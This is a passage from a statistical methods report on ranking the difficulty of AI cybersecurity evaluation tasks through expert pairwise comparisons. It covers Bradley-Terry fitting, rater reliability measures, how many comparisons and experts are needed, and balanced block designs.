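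For task B, the eight comparisons with A each contribute 0.242 to the total information, and the two with D each contribute 0.124. The total is 2.18, which gives a standard error of 0.68. In the 40-task battery, a task compared once with each of the 39 others would have a standard error of 0.32 if they all had the same score as it did. In practice scores differ, so the standard error would be larger. Halving a standard error takes four times as many comparisons.

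The rule treats the opponents' values as known, so it understates the error in small or sparsely connected sets. If the errors in B and C were independent, the difference between them would have a standard error of 0.96. The full calculation, which also allows for the errors in A and D, gives 1.28. A 95% interval for the difference runs from −1.1 to 3.9, so either task could be the harder one. Four direct comparisons of B with C would add slightly more information about that difference than the existing 24 answers contain. The model can estimate the difference between two tasks that were never compared, but indirect comparisons through other tasks are a poor substitute for direct ones when the order of that pair matters.

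### When the data give no scale

Suppose web security experts compare 20 tasks with one another, cryptographers compare another 20, and nobody compares tasks across the two groups. Adding 5 logits to the difficulty of every cryptography task would not change the probability of any answer, so the data cannot show which group is harder. To put all 40 tasks on one scale, the comparisons have to link them into a single network, which takes at least 39 pairs.

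Even a linked network may not give every task a finite value. If a task wins all its comparisons, raising its value always makes the answers more probable, so its best estimate is infinite. The estimate for a task that always loses is minus infinity. This happens easily when each task has few comparisons. A task with a 90% chance of winning each of ten comparisons wins all ten 35% of the time.

A group of tasks can cause the same failure even when each task has both wins and losses. In the four-task example, experts compared A or B with C or D eight times, and A or B won seven of these comparisons. In the eighth, an expert judged D harder than A. If that expert had answered the other way, the fitting procedure would have moved A and B further and further from C and D without limit, even though every task would still have had at least three wins and three losses.

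Lester Ford showed in 1957 that finite estimates exist if and only if the tasks cannot be divided into two groups such that one group won every comparison between them. Equivalently, a chain of wins must lead from each task to every other. Butler and Whelan (2000), in *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model*, turn this condition into a quick check that sorts pairs of tasks into three kinds: those whose odds the data can estimate, those with an estimated probability of 0 or 1, and those that the data give no basis for comparing. They advise running the check before fitting, because a program that reaches its iteration limit has usually run into infinite values and may still print large, meaningless numbers.

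### Penalties and the bias they can leave

The usual fix is to add a few fictitious comparisons. Newman gives every task two against a task of average difficulty, one won and one lost. This amounts to assuming, before seeing any answers, that a task's probability of beating the average one is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. A task that won all ten of its comparisons against average opponents then counts as having won 11 and lost 1, so its value is the natural logarithm of 11, or 2.4 logits. A task that won all three of its comparisons would get 1.4. Tasks with few comparisons stay nearer the middle of the scale, which is usually sensible.

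The imaginary comparisons also link separate parts of a network, so a program will put the web and cryptography tasks on one scale even if no expert has compared tasks across the two groups. The estimated gap between the groups then comes almost entirely from the assumption that each is centred on the same average. An evaluator should collect some comparisons across the groups instead of relying on that assumption.

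The choice of penalty matters mainly when pairs are not chosen at random. Hamilton and Tawn (2024), in *Parameter estimation methods in Comparative Judgement*, tested four penalties on simulated exercises with 100 items, each compared 20 times. With random pairs, all four gave nearly unbiased values. They also tested a Swiss system, which, as in chess tournaments, pairs items that have won about equally often. There, all four penalties stretched the scale, three of them badly, putting strong items too high and weak ones too low.

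The penalty that seems most common in educational research was among those three. No More Marking, a widely used platform for comparative judgement, applies it through a standard software package. The penalty adjusts an item's number of wins by 0.3 × (1 − 2 × its share of wins). If strong items are mostly compared with each other, the best might win only 60% of its comparisons, and the adjustment would be a negligible −0.06. The penalty that did best replaces the share of wins with the item's average estimated chance of beating each of the others. If that average is 95%, the adjustment is −0.27, regardless of which items the item was compared with.

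Hamilton and Tawn found the same problem in real judgements of 150 essays from GCSE English, an exam that pupils in England take at 16. Pooling three studies gave the best estimate of the true spread, a standard deviation between 1.24 and 1.52 logits, depending on the penalty. The adaptive study alone gave 4.60 with no penalty, 3.76 with the common penalty at a strength of 0.3, and 1.91 with the better penalty at the same strength. Raising the better penalty's strength to 0.5 lowered the figure to 1.43, but that strength compressed the scale too much when the pairs were random, so no single setting suits every design. A stretched scale also inflates measures of reliability such as SSR.

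For adaptive designs, Hamilton and Tawn prefer a bootstrap, which corrects the bias by simulation. The analyst fits the scale, uses the fitted values to simulate the whole exercise many times with the same rule for choosing pairs, and refits the scale to each simulation. The average difference between the fitted and refitted values estimates the bias, which the analyst then subtracts. In their simulations this removed nearly all the bias, but it works only if the analyst knows the exact rule that chose the pairs. For random pairs, they recommend a penalty devised by the statistician David Firth, which doesn't require the analyst to choose its strength. Nobody appears to have repeated these tests on AI evaluation tasks, though the mechanism behind the bias depends on which items are compared with each other, not on what the items are.

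### Ties and rankings

The simplest way to handle a tie is to count it as half a win for each task. Butler and Whelan note that this breaks the model's assumptions about probabilities but works well for estimating strengths. The statistician Roger Davidson's model treats a tie as a third possible answer, which is most likely when two tasks are equally hard. One extra number sets how often experts declare ties overall, and a tie still counts as half a win for each task. The model is mainly useful for predicting how often ties will occur. A similar number can measure any advantage of being shown first, which taste-testers have to allow for, but showing the two tasks in random order is easier.

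The Plackett-Luce model treats a short ranking as a series of choices and multiplies their probabilities. The four tasks in the example have strengths of 2.91, 2.03, 0.49 and 0.34. An expert who ranks all four picks A first with probability 2.91/5.78 = 0.50, then B from the remaining three with probability 0.71, then C over D with probability 0.59. The order A, B, C, D has a probability of 0.21, compared with 1 in 24 for a random order. If the expert names only the hardest and the easiest, the analyst can add the probabilities of the two orders that fit the answer. The likelihood is again a product over all the answers, so rankings and pairs can go into the same analysis. Repeated updates work here too. In tests reported in *Efficient inference of rankings from multi-body comparisons* (2025), a version modelled on Newman's cut the number of passes by a factor of 5 to 400.

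A Plackett-Luce model gives different probabilities depending on whether it builds the order from the hardest task down or from the easiest up, so experts should all rank in the direction the model assumes.

### Counting without a model

The Borda count needs no statistical model. In a ranking of four tasks, the hardest gets three points, the second hardest two, the third hardest one and the easiest none. The final order is based on each task's average points across rankings. In pairwise comparisons, a task's score is the share of its comparisons in which it was judged harder.

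Counting wins produces exactly the same order as the Bradley-Terry model if every task has met every other equally often. Every task has then faced the same opposition, so one with more wins always gets a higher value. An evaluator with all 780 comparisons, or with the 130 sets of four in which every pair appears once, could rank the battery by adding up wins in a spreadsheet. The count would be safer than the model if experts' probabilities followed a curve other than the logistic one. However, it gives only an order, not distances in logits, and it can mislead when data are incomplete, as when it ties B with C. Comparing the two orders is a quick check, since a task ranked very differently in the two has probably met unusual opponents.

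### Experts who differ in reliability

So far every answer has counted equally. *Pairwise Ranking Aggregation in a Crowdsourced Setting* (Chen, Bennett and colleagues, 2013) instead accounts for each rater's reliability. Its model, Crowd-BT, was designed for paid online workers and gives each rater a probability of reporting the true preference. A careful rater has a probability near 1. A rater who clicks at random has a probability of 0.5, and the model gives their answers no weight. A probability near 0 means the rater has the question backwards, so the model reverses their answers. The model estimates the raters' reliability and the scale together, based on how well each rater's answers match the emerging order.

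Aczel and colleagues use a model in which a rater follows the Bradley-Terry probabilities some of the time and picks at random otherwise. The model is mathematically equivalent to Crowd-BT without raters who tend to answer backwards, but its fitting method is more stable and starts from mild assumptions about each rater. They tested it on judgements of 28 image-compression systems, resampling the raters 10,000 times. With all raters included, the new model found the best system in 99% of the samples, compared with 75% for a Bradley-Terry model that treats all raters alike. The full ranking barely improved, with a Kendall correlation of 0.921 against the reference ranking for both models. Among raters who had passed checks of their eyesight and displays, both models found the best system at least 98% of the time.

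Two of the three researchers worked for Mabyduck, a company that sells this kind of evaluation and paid for the image study. Even if the results are accurate, the gain is mostly in picking a winner from careless raters' answers. Someone ranking a full set of tasks with a few screened experts should expect a much smaller gain.

Experts with limited knowledge mostly get close pairs wrong, but a rater who sometimes flips a coin gets obvious pairs wrong nearly as often, so coin-flipping is also a poor model of a weak expert. *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth* (Xu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) instead multiplies the difference in strength between two items by a sensitivity for each judge. A judge with a sensitivity of 0.5 picks the stronger of two items 4 logits apart 88% of the time, compared with 74% for a rater who flips a coin half the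 time. In the paper's simulations, a model that ignored differences in sensitivity gave 95% intervals that contained the true value less than 95% of the time. Adding data made this worse, because the intervals shrank around biased estimates.

All these models measure agreement with the other raters rather than correctness. If only one of nine experts notices a shortcut that makes several tasks easy, that expert's answers will look unreliable and lose weight. When an expert's estimated reliability is low, it is worth asking for an explanation before discounting the answers.

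### Whether one scale fits

The Bradley-Terry model assumes that a single number per task explains every comparison. This assumption may not hold for difficulty, because one task may need more knowledge of cryptography and another more patience, and experts may weigh these differently from pair to pair.

Cycles are the clearest sign of a problem with an expert's judgements. If an expert judges A harder than B, B harder than C and C harder than A, the judgements form a cycle, and no single order fits all three. A few cycles don't prove there is a problem, because judgements of three equally hard tasks form one a quarter of the time by chance. Among 40 tasks there are 9,880 sets of three, so an expert who judged all 780 pairs at random would produce about 2,470 cycles. A knowledgeable expert should produce far fewer, mostly among tasks with similar values on the scale. Cycles among tasks far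 apart on the scale suggest that the expert interpreted the question differently at different times.

Cycles can also appear when every expert is consistent. Suppose three experts rank tasks from hardest to easiest, one as A, B, C, another as B, C, A and the third as C, A, B. Two of the three then judge A harder than B, two judge B harder than C, and two judge C harder than A. Each task wins three of its six comparisons, so the model gives all three the same value. An analyst who fits only the pooled answers would see a tie and miss that every expert sees a clear order.

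Surprises reveal misfit even when the data are too sparse to contain many cycles. Dividing each surprise by its standard deviation, the square root of p(1 − p), makes them comparable, and the squares of the resulting values should average about 1. When a task loses to one that is 3 logits below it, the squared value is about 20. One such upset is unremarkable, but several involving the same task suggest that its brief is unclear or that its difficulty is of another kind. Several from the same expert suggest an error or a different reading of the question. Bramley counts the ability to find odd scripts and judges among the method's main advantages.

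Repeated answers also allow a test of the whole scale. For each pair, the analyst squares the gap between actual and expected wins and divides it by the number of answers times p(1 − p). In the four-task example, the five results add up to 1.6. Chance alone would give about 2 (five pairs minus three freely estimated values), so there is no sign of misfit, although 24 answers are too few to reveal anything but a large one.

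None of these checks shows whether the answers were independent. Bramley doubts that they are, because judges remember scripts. One misjudged task can then spoil several comparisons, as it can within a ranking, and the standard errors come out too small. Bramley's claim that comparisons can be missing non-randomly without affecting the results also depends on there being a single scale. If cryptographers judge only cryptography tasks, and rate difficulty differently from web specialists, the few comparisons that link the two groups determine where all the cryptography tasks are placed on the scale. If the surprising answers cluster by expert or by kind of task, the evaluator can reword the question and ask again, or fit the groups separately and report two scales.

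## How many comparisons and raters a given reliability needs

A standard error describes the precision of one task's scale value. The precision a ranking needs depends on how far apart the tasks are. An error of half a logit hardly matters between tasks 3 logits apart, but it can easily reverse two tasks that are 0.1 logits apart. Reliability accounts for both the errors and the spread of the tasks. It is the share, from 0 to 1, of the variation in the estimated values that comes from real differences between tasks.

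### Two measures of reliability

Most comparison studies report scale separation reliability (SSR). The analyst takes the variance of the scale values, SD², and the average of their squared standard errors, MSE:

SSR = (SD² − MSE) / SD²

If the values of 40 tasks have a variance of 3.0 and the average squared standard error is 0.6, SSR is 2.4/3.0 = 0.8.

The formula doesn't account for who gave the answers. One expert who makes 400 comparisons and consistently applies an eccentric view of difficulty can produce a higher SSR than 20 experts who make 20 each and disagree a little. Adding a few trivially easy tasks to the battery also raises SSR by increasing the variance, even though the order of the other tasks is no more certain. SSR is also too high when earlier answers determine which pairs the experts see next.

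Split-half reliability takes account of which rater gave each answer. The analyst divides the raters at random into two groups, fits the Bradley-Terry model to each group's answers, and correlates the two sets of scale values. A single split may produce a high correlation by chance, so the analyst repeats the process, typically 100 times, and reports the median correlation.

Each half has only half the answers, so this figure understates the reliability of the full scale. The usual correction for a split-half correlation r is 2r/(1 + r), which turns 0.70 into 0.82. Split-half reliability also misses any error that the two halves share. If every expert overrates cryptography tasks, both halves will too, and the correlation will still be high. The estimate is unstable with few raters because there are few ways to split them. Four people, for example, can be split into two pairs in only three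 ways.

Researchers have disagreed about whether SSR can substitute for the split-half correlation. Verhavert, De Maeyer and colleagues (2017), in *Scale Separation Reliability*, compared the two in 27 sets of judgements, mostly of student work, and concluded that SSR estimated the correlation quite well. But their standard was generous, because they counted a gap of up to 0.3 as small. The widest gap consistent with their data was about 0.4.

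A larger study found that SSR was consistently higher than split-half reliability. Kinnear, Jones and Davies (2025), in *Comparative judgement as a research tool*, recalculated both measures from the original answers in 101 judging sessions. The median SSR was 0.91 and the median split-half reliability was 0.79. (One sentence in the paper mistakenly describes SSR as the lower of the two, which contradicts these medians and the rest of the text.) In one unpublished session with nine novice judges, SSR was 0.76 and split-half reliability was only 0.26.

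Kinnear and colleagues fitted a line predicting split-half reliability from SSR, using the 64 sessions without adaptive pair selection. The last column below corrects for halving the group, so it estimates how well the full group's scale would correlate with one from a new group of the same size.

| SSR | Predicted split-half reliability | After correction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.7 | 0.38 | 0.55 |
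| 0.8 | 0.58 | 0.73 |
| 0.9 | 0.77 | 0.87 |

Many researchers accept an SSR of 0.7, but on this evidence a second group of experts could produce a noticeably different list. Kinnear and colleagues recommend at least 0.8. They also calculated SSR from one half of the raters and correlated that half's scale with the other half's. When the first half's SSR was above 0.8, the correlation was above 0.7 in 32 of 35 sessions.

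### What reliability means for the order of 40 tasks

A reliability of 0.8 still leaves many pairs in the wrong order. If scale values and errors are both normally distributed, the correlation between estimated and true values is the square root of the reliability, and this correlation determines the expected number of reversed pairs. "True" values here are those that unlimited answers from the same kind of expert would give.

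| Reliability | Correlation with true values | Pairs in the wrong order, of 780 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.7 | 0.84 | 144 |
| 0.8 | 0.89 | 115 |
| 0.9 | 0.95 | 80 |

Most of the reversed pairs are close neighbours. A reliability of 0.8 is probably enough to sort tasks into easy, medium and hard, but 0.9 is a more sensible target for a calculation like SaferAI's, which depends on exact ranks.

### A planning rule

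Before asking any expert a question, an evaluator can estimate how many comparisons are needed, but must guess how widely the true scale values are spread. Suppose their standard deviation is 1.5 logits and pairs are chosen at random. The difference between the two tasks in a pair then has a standard deviation of 1.5 × √2, or 2.12 logits. If these differences follow a normal distribution, the information from one comparison, p(1 − p), averages 0.146.

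A task that appears in n comparisons therefore collects about 0.146n units, and its squared standard error is about 1/(0.146n). Reliability is the true variance divided by the sum of the true variance and the squared error:

reliability = 1.5² / (1.5² + 1/(0.146n))

With ten comparisons per task, the squared error is 0.68 and the reliability is 2.25/2.93 = 0.77. The table repeats the calculation for narrower spreads.

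| Spread of true values | Information per comparison | 10 per task | 20 per task | 37 per task | Needed for 0.8 | Needed for 0.9 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.5 logits | 0.146 | 0.77 | 0.87 | 0.92 | 12 | 27 |
| 1.0 logit | 0.182 | 0.64 | 0.78 | 0.87 | 22 | 50 |
| 0.75 logits | 0.203 | 0.53 | 0.70 | 0.81 | 35 | 79 |

Halving the spread almost triples the number of comparisons needed. Each comparison becomes slightly more informative, because more pairs are close, but the differences between tasks are half as large. For 40 tasks, a reliability of 0.8 takes about 240 comparisons in total with the widest spread and about 700 with the narrowest.

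The spread depends on the experts as well as the tasks. Hasty experts or unclear briefs make the answers less consistent, which narrows the spread. A battery of only hard exploits would also have a narrow spread.

The rule slightly overestimates reliability because it applies the average information to every task. The easiest and hardest tasks collect less than the average, since most of their opponents are far from them in difficulty. Allowing for that lowers the three figures in the first row to 0.75, 0.85 and 0.92. Like the standard-error formula behind it, the rule also leaves out uncertainty in the opponents' values, and it assumes that all experts share one scale.

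The rule does well on at least one real data set. Verhavert and colleagues describe an exercise in which 55 teachers compared 135 pupils' essays about having children, with 18 comparisons per essay. Based on those data, a later simulation study used 1.59 as a realistic variance, which is a spread of 1.26 logits. For that spread and 18 comparisons per essay, the rule gives 0.82, and the reported SSR was 0.81. The test is partly circular, since the spread came from the same judgements.

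The same calculation gives a rough error in ranks, for an evaluator who cares more about places in a list than logits. With a spread of 1.5 logits, about ten or eleven of the 40 tasks fall within each logit near the middle of the scale. After 20 comparisons per task, a task in the middle has a standard error of 0.53 logits, or about six places. After 37 comparisons per task, the error is still about four places.

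### What past studies found

The highest of three published recommendations is four times the lowest, largely because they serve different purposes. The table shows how many expert judgements each would require for the 40-task battery.

| Recommendation | Comparisons per task | Total for 40 tasks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2019 meta-analysis, for an SSR of 0.70 | 10–14 | 200–280 |
| Kinnear and colleagues, for an SSR of 0.80 | 20 | 400 |
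| 2019 meta-analysis, for an SSR of 0.90 | 26–37 | 520–740 |
| Simulation study, for an accurate SSR | 41 | 820 |

The 2019 meta-analysis came from the same research group as *Scale Separation Reliability*. Kinnear and colleagues describe it as covering 49 sets of comparisons from education, none of them adaptive. Of the study characteristics it examined, only the number of comparisons per item was significantly related to SSR. Its ranges are close to the planning rule's results for a spread of about 1.25 logits, which are 9 comparisons for a reliability of 0.70 and 35 for 0.90.

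The highest figure comes from a simulation by Crompvoets, Béguin and Sijtsma (2022) in *On the Bias and Stability of the Results of Comparative Judgment*. They generated answers for 20 to 100 items with known true values, then added random comparisons one at a time, up to 200 per item, refitting the scale after each. This let them compare SSR with the real reliability, which they defined as the squared correlation between true and estimated values. They asked how many comparisons are needed for SSR to underestimate the real reliability by no more than 0.10 in 95% of cases.

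Crompvoets and colleagues' figure of 41 comparisons per item is for the worst case they recommend planning for, with only 20 items and a true variance of 0.5 (a spread of 0.71 logits). That many are needed to measure reliability well, but a scale may be reliable with far fewer. For 40 tasks, it would mean 820 comparisons, more than showing every pair once. An evaluator with 40 tasks can instead use their results for 30 and 50 items. Both sizes needed 32 comparisons per item with a variance of 0.5, and 15 to 17 with variances of 1.59 and 3, which are on either side of the 2.25 assumed in the planning rule.

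Kinnear and colleagues have the broadest evidence. They found 102 eligible papers, obtained data for 33 and added eight reports that other researchers suggested. The data covered 101 sessions. About three quarters came from education, but others involved images of solar eruptions, computer interfaces and Brazilian government ministries. In the session that is probably closest to ranking evaluation tasks, PhD students compared the difficulty of mathematics exam questions, making 1,000 comparisons each. The median session had 40 items and 22 raters.

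Their evidence for 20 comparisons in particular is weaker than their recommendation implies. They split the non-adaptive sessions into three groups, with cut-offs at 20 and 37 comparisons per item, and neither measure of reliability differed significantly between the lowest and middle groups. Comparisons per item explained only 28% of the variance in SSR. Their fitted line predicts an SSR of 0.83 with 10 comparisons, 0.85 with 20 and 0.87 with 37, a much slower rise than the planning rule gives.

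The likely reason is that the line compares different studies, each with its own material and raters. Three sessions in which members of the public compared samples of coffee, ice cream and pizza had an SSR below 0.8 despite more than 100 comparisons per item, because people like different things. When raters disagree that much, the pooled answers to most pairs are close to even and the scale has little spread. Within one battery, where the tasks and experts stay the same, more comparisons should help as much as the rule predicts if the experts broadly agree.

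### Ten comparisons or twenty

In the discussion section of their 2025 meta-analysis, Kinnear and colleagues recommend multiplying the number of items by ten to get the total number of comparisons, so 40 tasks need 400 comparisons. Each comparison involves two items, so each task appears 20 times. The abstract recommends "ten comparisons for every representation", a representation being an item to be judged, which could be misread as each task appearing in ten comparisons, for a total of only 200. In their guide, Jones and Davies also multiply the number of items by ten, so 50 items need 500 comparisons.

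The misreading has already reached practitioners. RM Compare's *Fewer Comparisons, Higher Bar*, written for users of a comparative-judgement platform, suggests starting from about ten comparisons per item "instead of locking in 26–37". But the 26–37 range counts how many times each item appears, so the matching figure from the new study is 20.

Kinnear and colleagues make a similar slip themselves. For unfamiliar kinds of material, which would include AI evaluation tasks, they recommend also reporting split-half reliability, with at least 20 comparisons per item. They then explain this as multiplying the number of items by 20, which would give 40 comparisons per item because each comparison involves two items. They want each half of the raters to supply at least ten comparisons per item, and 400 comparisons are enough for that with 40 tasks.

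### Why the number of raters matters separately

The calculation so far has treated 400 answers as equally useful whoever gives them, but the number of experts also matters because experts make two kinds of error. Some errors are random, such as misreading a brief or guessing between two similar tasks, and these average out as the expert answers more questions. Others are consistent. A web security specialist may always find cryptography tasks harder than colleagues do, and asking the same specialist another 200 questions will only measure that opinion more precisely, whereas answers from other people can average it out. Adding people from the same field won't remove opinions that everyone in it shares, so it helps to recruit experts with different backgrounds.

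The intraclass correlation (ICC) measures how well one rater's scores can substitute for another's. It splits the variance of the scores into a part due to tasks, a part due to raters being generally harsh or lenient, and a remainder. The agreement version is the task variance divided by the total variance. The consistency version leaves the variance due to harshness or leniency out of the total, which suits a ranking because a harsh rater can still put the tasks in the right order.

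SaferAI's pilot is one of the few chances to calculate the ICC on AI evaluation tasks. The four experts' estimates for the five Cybench tasks divide as follows.

| Source of variance | Variance (squared percentage points) | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tasks | 105 | 45% |
| Experts' general level | 73 | 31% |
| Remainder | 55 | 24% |

The ICC is therefore 0.45 for agreement and 105/(105 + 55) = 0.66 for consistency. *Intraclass correlation* (Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen, 2019) recommends calculating both versions and treats a gap like this as a sign of systematic differences between raters. Here, two experts gave much higher probabilities than the other two. The 0.66 probably overstates the experts' reliability, as their W of 0.95 did, because the five tasks were so easy to tell apart.

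The Spearman-Brown formula predicts the reliability of an average over k raters from the reliability of one, ρ:

reliability of k raters = kρ / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

If one rater has a reliability of 0.4, six raters together have a reliability of 2.4/3.0 = 0.8, and reaching 0.9 takes 14. The correction for split halves is the same formula with k = 2. Reliability divided by one minus reliability grows in proportion to k, the number of raters. That ratio is 4 at a reliability of 0.8 and 9 at 0.9, so going from 0.8 to 0.9 always takes 2.25 times as many raters. The planning rule for comparisons has the same form, with n in place of k.

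The reliability of real groups of raters follows the formula closely. In *Better Together*, people scored intelligence reports against a rubric, and the reliability of their average score was 0.50 for two raters, 0.61 for three and 0.90 for 15. From the two-rater figure, the formula predicts 0.60 for three raters and 0.88 for 15.

A single expert's reliability can be well below 0.4. In *How well do large language models answer postoperative lumbar fusion questions?*, three raters scored AI answers to patients' questions. The reliability of one rater was 0.52 for overall quality, 0.25 for accuracy and 0.15 for relevance. By the formula, reaching 0.8 would take four raters for overall quality, 12 for accuracy and 22 for relevance. These raters scored answers, though, and comparisons of task difficulty might be more or less reliable.

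### Separating personal views from noise

A generalizability analysis uses the variance components to predict how reliable a different plan would be, such as one with more raters and fewer questions per rater. To do that, it has to split the remaining variance into stable personal views and passing noise. The evaluator can separate the two by giving each expert some of the same pairs twice, with a long gap in between. An unusual answer is probably a stable view if the expert repeats it, and noise if it changes.

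For comparisons, a simple version adds one term to the error in the planning rule. Let V be the variance of personal views about individual tasks, in squared logits, r the number of raters, and n the number of comparisons per task from all raters together:

squared error = V/r + 1/(0.146n)

More comparisons reduce only the second term. Suppose the true values have a standard deviation of 1.5 logits and V is 1, so an expert's stable opinion of a task typically differs from the group's by about a logit. (The value of V is assumed, since nobody seems to have published an estimate for evaluation tasks.) With two experts, the first term stays at 0.5 however many comparisons they make, so reliability cannot exceed 2.25/2.75 = 0.82. Ten experts who make 40 comparisons each, or 400 in total, reach 0.84.

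SSR can miss this problem, because its standard errors contain only the second term. It may also overstate the reliability of small groups of specialists. In the data of Verhavert and colleagues, seven human-resources consultants compared 42 job applicants' CVs and reached an SSR of 0.88 with 22 comparisons per CV. A group of 51 psychology students judging the same CVs reached only 0.62 with 15. At the consultants' rate, 15 comparisons would have given 0.83, so the number of comparisons explains little of the gap. Nine professors of medicine also did better than 35 laypeople at judging students' reflections on their internships, with an SSR of 0.77 from 19 comparisons against 0.67 from 30. Each expert comparison seems to have been worth about three from a novice. But SSR cannot show whether another seven consultants would have chosen the same applicants.

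### The missing effect of rater numbers

Kinnear and colleagues report a result that appears to contradict all this. When they tried to predict reliability from the numbers of raters, comparisons and items together, the number of raters was not a significant predictor of either measure.

For SSR the result is unsurprising, since the formula doesn't use the number of raters. For split-half reliability, having ten times as many raters was associated with an estimated increase of 0.08, compared with 0.11 for ten times as many comparisons. The standard error of the rater estimate was 0.06, so the true effect could be anything from slightly negative to about 0.2. Dropping the number of raters from the model raised the estimate for comparisons from 0.11 to 0.17. This suggests that sessions with more raters also tended to have more comparisons, and that 64 sessions were too few to separate the two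 effects.

The data also provide little evidence about very small groups, since only 21 of the 101 sessions had ten raters or fewer. In a session with two raters, split-half reliability would be the correlation between two individuals, and the analyst couldn't tell which of them was unusual.

Kinnear and colleagues repeat earlier advice to use at least ten judges, so that the scale reflects collective expertise. This is a rule of thumb, but it fits the Spearman-Brown formula reasonably well. With a single-rater reliability of 0.4, ten raters would reach 0.87 and nine, the number SaferAI recruited, would reach 0.86, so losing one expert from a group that size makes little difference. Going from nine to three would lower reliability to 0.67.

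### Dividing a fixed budget

Each new expert has to read the tasks before comparing them, which takes five hours at the pace of SaferAI's pilot. Without this reading time, it would always be best to spread the comparisons over as many experts as possible. The table shows ways to divide 60 expert hours, assuming two minutes per comparison and the same spread of 1.5 logits and V of 1 as before.

| Experts | Comparisons each | Total comparisons | Reliability |
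| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 750 | 1,500 | 0.79 |
| 3 | 450 | 1,350 | 0.84 |
| 4 | 300 | 1,200 | 0.86 |
| 6 | 150 | 900 | 0.88 |
| 8 | 75 | 600 | 0.86 |
| 10 | 30 | 300 | 0.80 |

Six experts do best, but anything from four to eight is nearly as good. With two experts, personal views account for most of the error. With ten, reading takes 50 of the 60 hours, leaving too little time for judging.

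Shortening the briefs affects reliability and the best number of experts more than any rearrangement of comparisons. If experts can read each brief in two minutes, reading takes 80 minutes per person. Ten experts could then make 140 comparisons each and reach a reliability of 0.92, and the best number of experts rises to about 15, which gives 0.93. This assumes that shorter briefs don't make the judgements worse. Fewer experts are needed if they largely agree; with a V of 0.25 and the original reading time, the best number is about four.

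### Starting with a pilot

It makes sense to collect the comparisons in stages, because the spread of the tasks and the amount by which experts' personal views differ aren't known in advance. In a first stage, ten experts might make 20 comparisons each, which is 200 in total, or ten per task. After the reading, the judging would take each expert about 40 minutes.

The evaluator can estimate the total number of comparisons required from the pilot's SSR, because the ratio of reliability to one minus reliability grows in proportion to the number of comparisons. If the pilot's SSR is 0.70, the ratio is 2.33. Reaching 0.80 requires a ratio of 4, which is 1.71 times as large, so the battery needs about 343 comparisons, 143 more than in the pilot. If the pilot's SSR is 0.60, the total rises to 533.

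Before collecting more judgements, the evaluator should compare SSR with the corrected split-half figure. If both are low and similar, noise is the main problem, and the same experts can answer more questions. If SSR is 0.80 but the corrected split-half figure is 0.60, the experts probably hold different views, and the money is better spent on new people. The Spearman-Brown formula then gives a rough estimate of how many experts are needed. If two halves of five experts each correlate at 0.60, the implied reliability of one expert is 0.6/(5 − 4 × 0.6) = 0.23, and reaching 0.8 takes about 13 experts who each do the same amount of judging. But with only five comparisons per task in each half, the evaluator will need a penalty to keep some task values finite, and should treat the correlation as a rough guide.

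RM Compare's advice to start small, watch SSR and add rounds only if necessary is sound in principle. But SSR rises and falls by chance, especially early on, so an evaluator who checks after every answer and stops as soon as SSR passes 0.8 will tend to stop when it happens to be high. It is safer to fix a few checkpoints in advance. In the simulations by Crompvoets and colleagues, SSR for a battery of about this size and spread became dependable to within 0.10 at about 16 comparisons per task, or 320 in total. At 200 comparisons an evaluator can revise the plan, but should stop only if SSR is well above the target and the split-half figure supports it. The simulated raters all shared one scale, so with real experts SSR may not be that dependable even at 320.

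## Fixed designs: which pairs or sets to show

A fixed design is a list of comparisons that the evaluator draws up before any expert answers. The baseline of 20 comparisons per task comes to 400 of the 780 pairs in the 40-task battery, so the evaluator has to decide which 380 to leave out. If the tasks are equally hard, arranging 200 comparisons in a chain leaves errors more than three times as large as spreading them well. Most results in this section follow from the mathematics of the statistical models, so they should hold for AI evaluation tasks to the extent that the models do, but nobody appears to have tested competing designs on such tasks.

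### Balanced blocks

*Incomplete Randomized Blocks* (Yates, 1936) deals with farm trials, where a uniform piece of land is often too small for every crop variety. In a balanced incomplete block design, each piece of land, or block, holds only some of the varieties, but every pair of varieties appears together in the same number of blocks. Here, a block is a set of tasks that an expert ranks in one answer.

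| Symbol | Meaning | 13 tasks | 40 tasks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| v | tasks | 13 | 40 |
| b | blocks | 13 | 130 |
| k | tasks in each block | 4 | 4 |
| r | blocks containing any one task | 4 | 13 |
| λ | blocks containing any one pair | 1 | 1 |

Two equations connect these numbers. The blocks have bk places in total, and each of the v tasks fills r of them, so bk = vr. Each task appears with k − 1 others in each of its r blocks, and with each of the v − 1 other tasks in λ blocks, so r(k − 1) = λ(v − 1).

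For 13 tasks, numbered from 0 to 12, the whole design is:

| Block | Tasks | Block | Tasks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0, 1, 3, 9 | 8 | 7, 8, 10, 3 |
| 2 | 1, 2, 4, 10 | 9 | 8, 9, 11, 4 |
| 3 | 2, 3, 5, 11 | 10 | 9, 10, 12, 5 |
| 4 | 3, 4, 6, 12 | 11 | 10, 11, 0, 6 |
| 5 | 4, 5, 7, 0 | 12 | 11, 12, 1, 7 |
| 6 | 5, 6, 8, 1 | 13 | 12, 0, 2, 8 |
| 7 | 6, 7, 9, 2 | | |

Each block adds 1 to every number in the block before it, returning to 0 after 12. The six pairs in the first block have gaps of 1, 2, 3, 6, 8 and 9, or 12, 11, 10, 7, 5 and 4 when counted the other way round the circle. Every gap from 1 to 12 occurs exactly once, so the 13 rankings cover all 78 pairs with no repeats.

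The same trick works for 40 tasks, numbered from 0 to 39, with four starting blocks:

- 0, 1, 4, 13
- 8, 10, 15, 32
- 1, 7, 15, 26
- 9, 19, 29, 39

Adding each whole number from 0 to 39 to each of the first three gives 120 blocks. The last one repeats after ten steps, so it gives only ten. Each of the 780 pairs appears in exactly one of the resulting 130 blocks.

*Using graphs to find the best block designs* (Bailey and Cameron, 2011) reviews proofs that a balanced design, if one exists, estimates the differences between items with the lowest average variance of any design with the same number and size of blocks. The proofs assume numerical measurements with equal errors. The closest equivalent for judgements is when all the tasks are equally hard.

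Many batteries have no balanced design of a reasonable size. SaferAI's Cybench list has 42 entries, and a balanced design with blocks of four would need every pair to appear together at least six times, which takes 861 blocks. The BountyBench list, with 47 entries, would take 1,081. An evaluator can instead use the design for 49 tasks, which has 196 blocks, and delete the unused task numbers. Some blocks then have fewer than four tasks, but every pair still appears together once.

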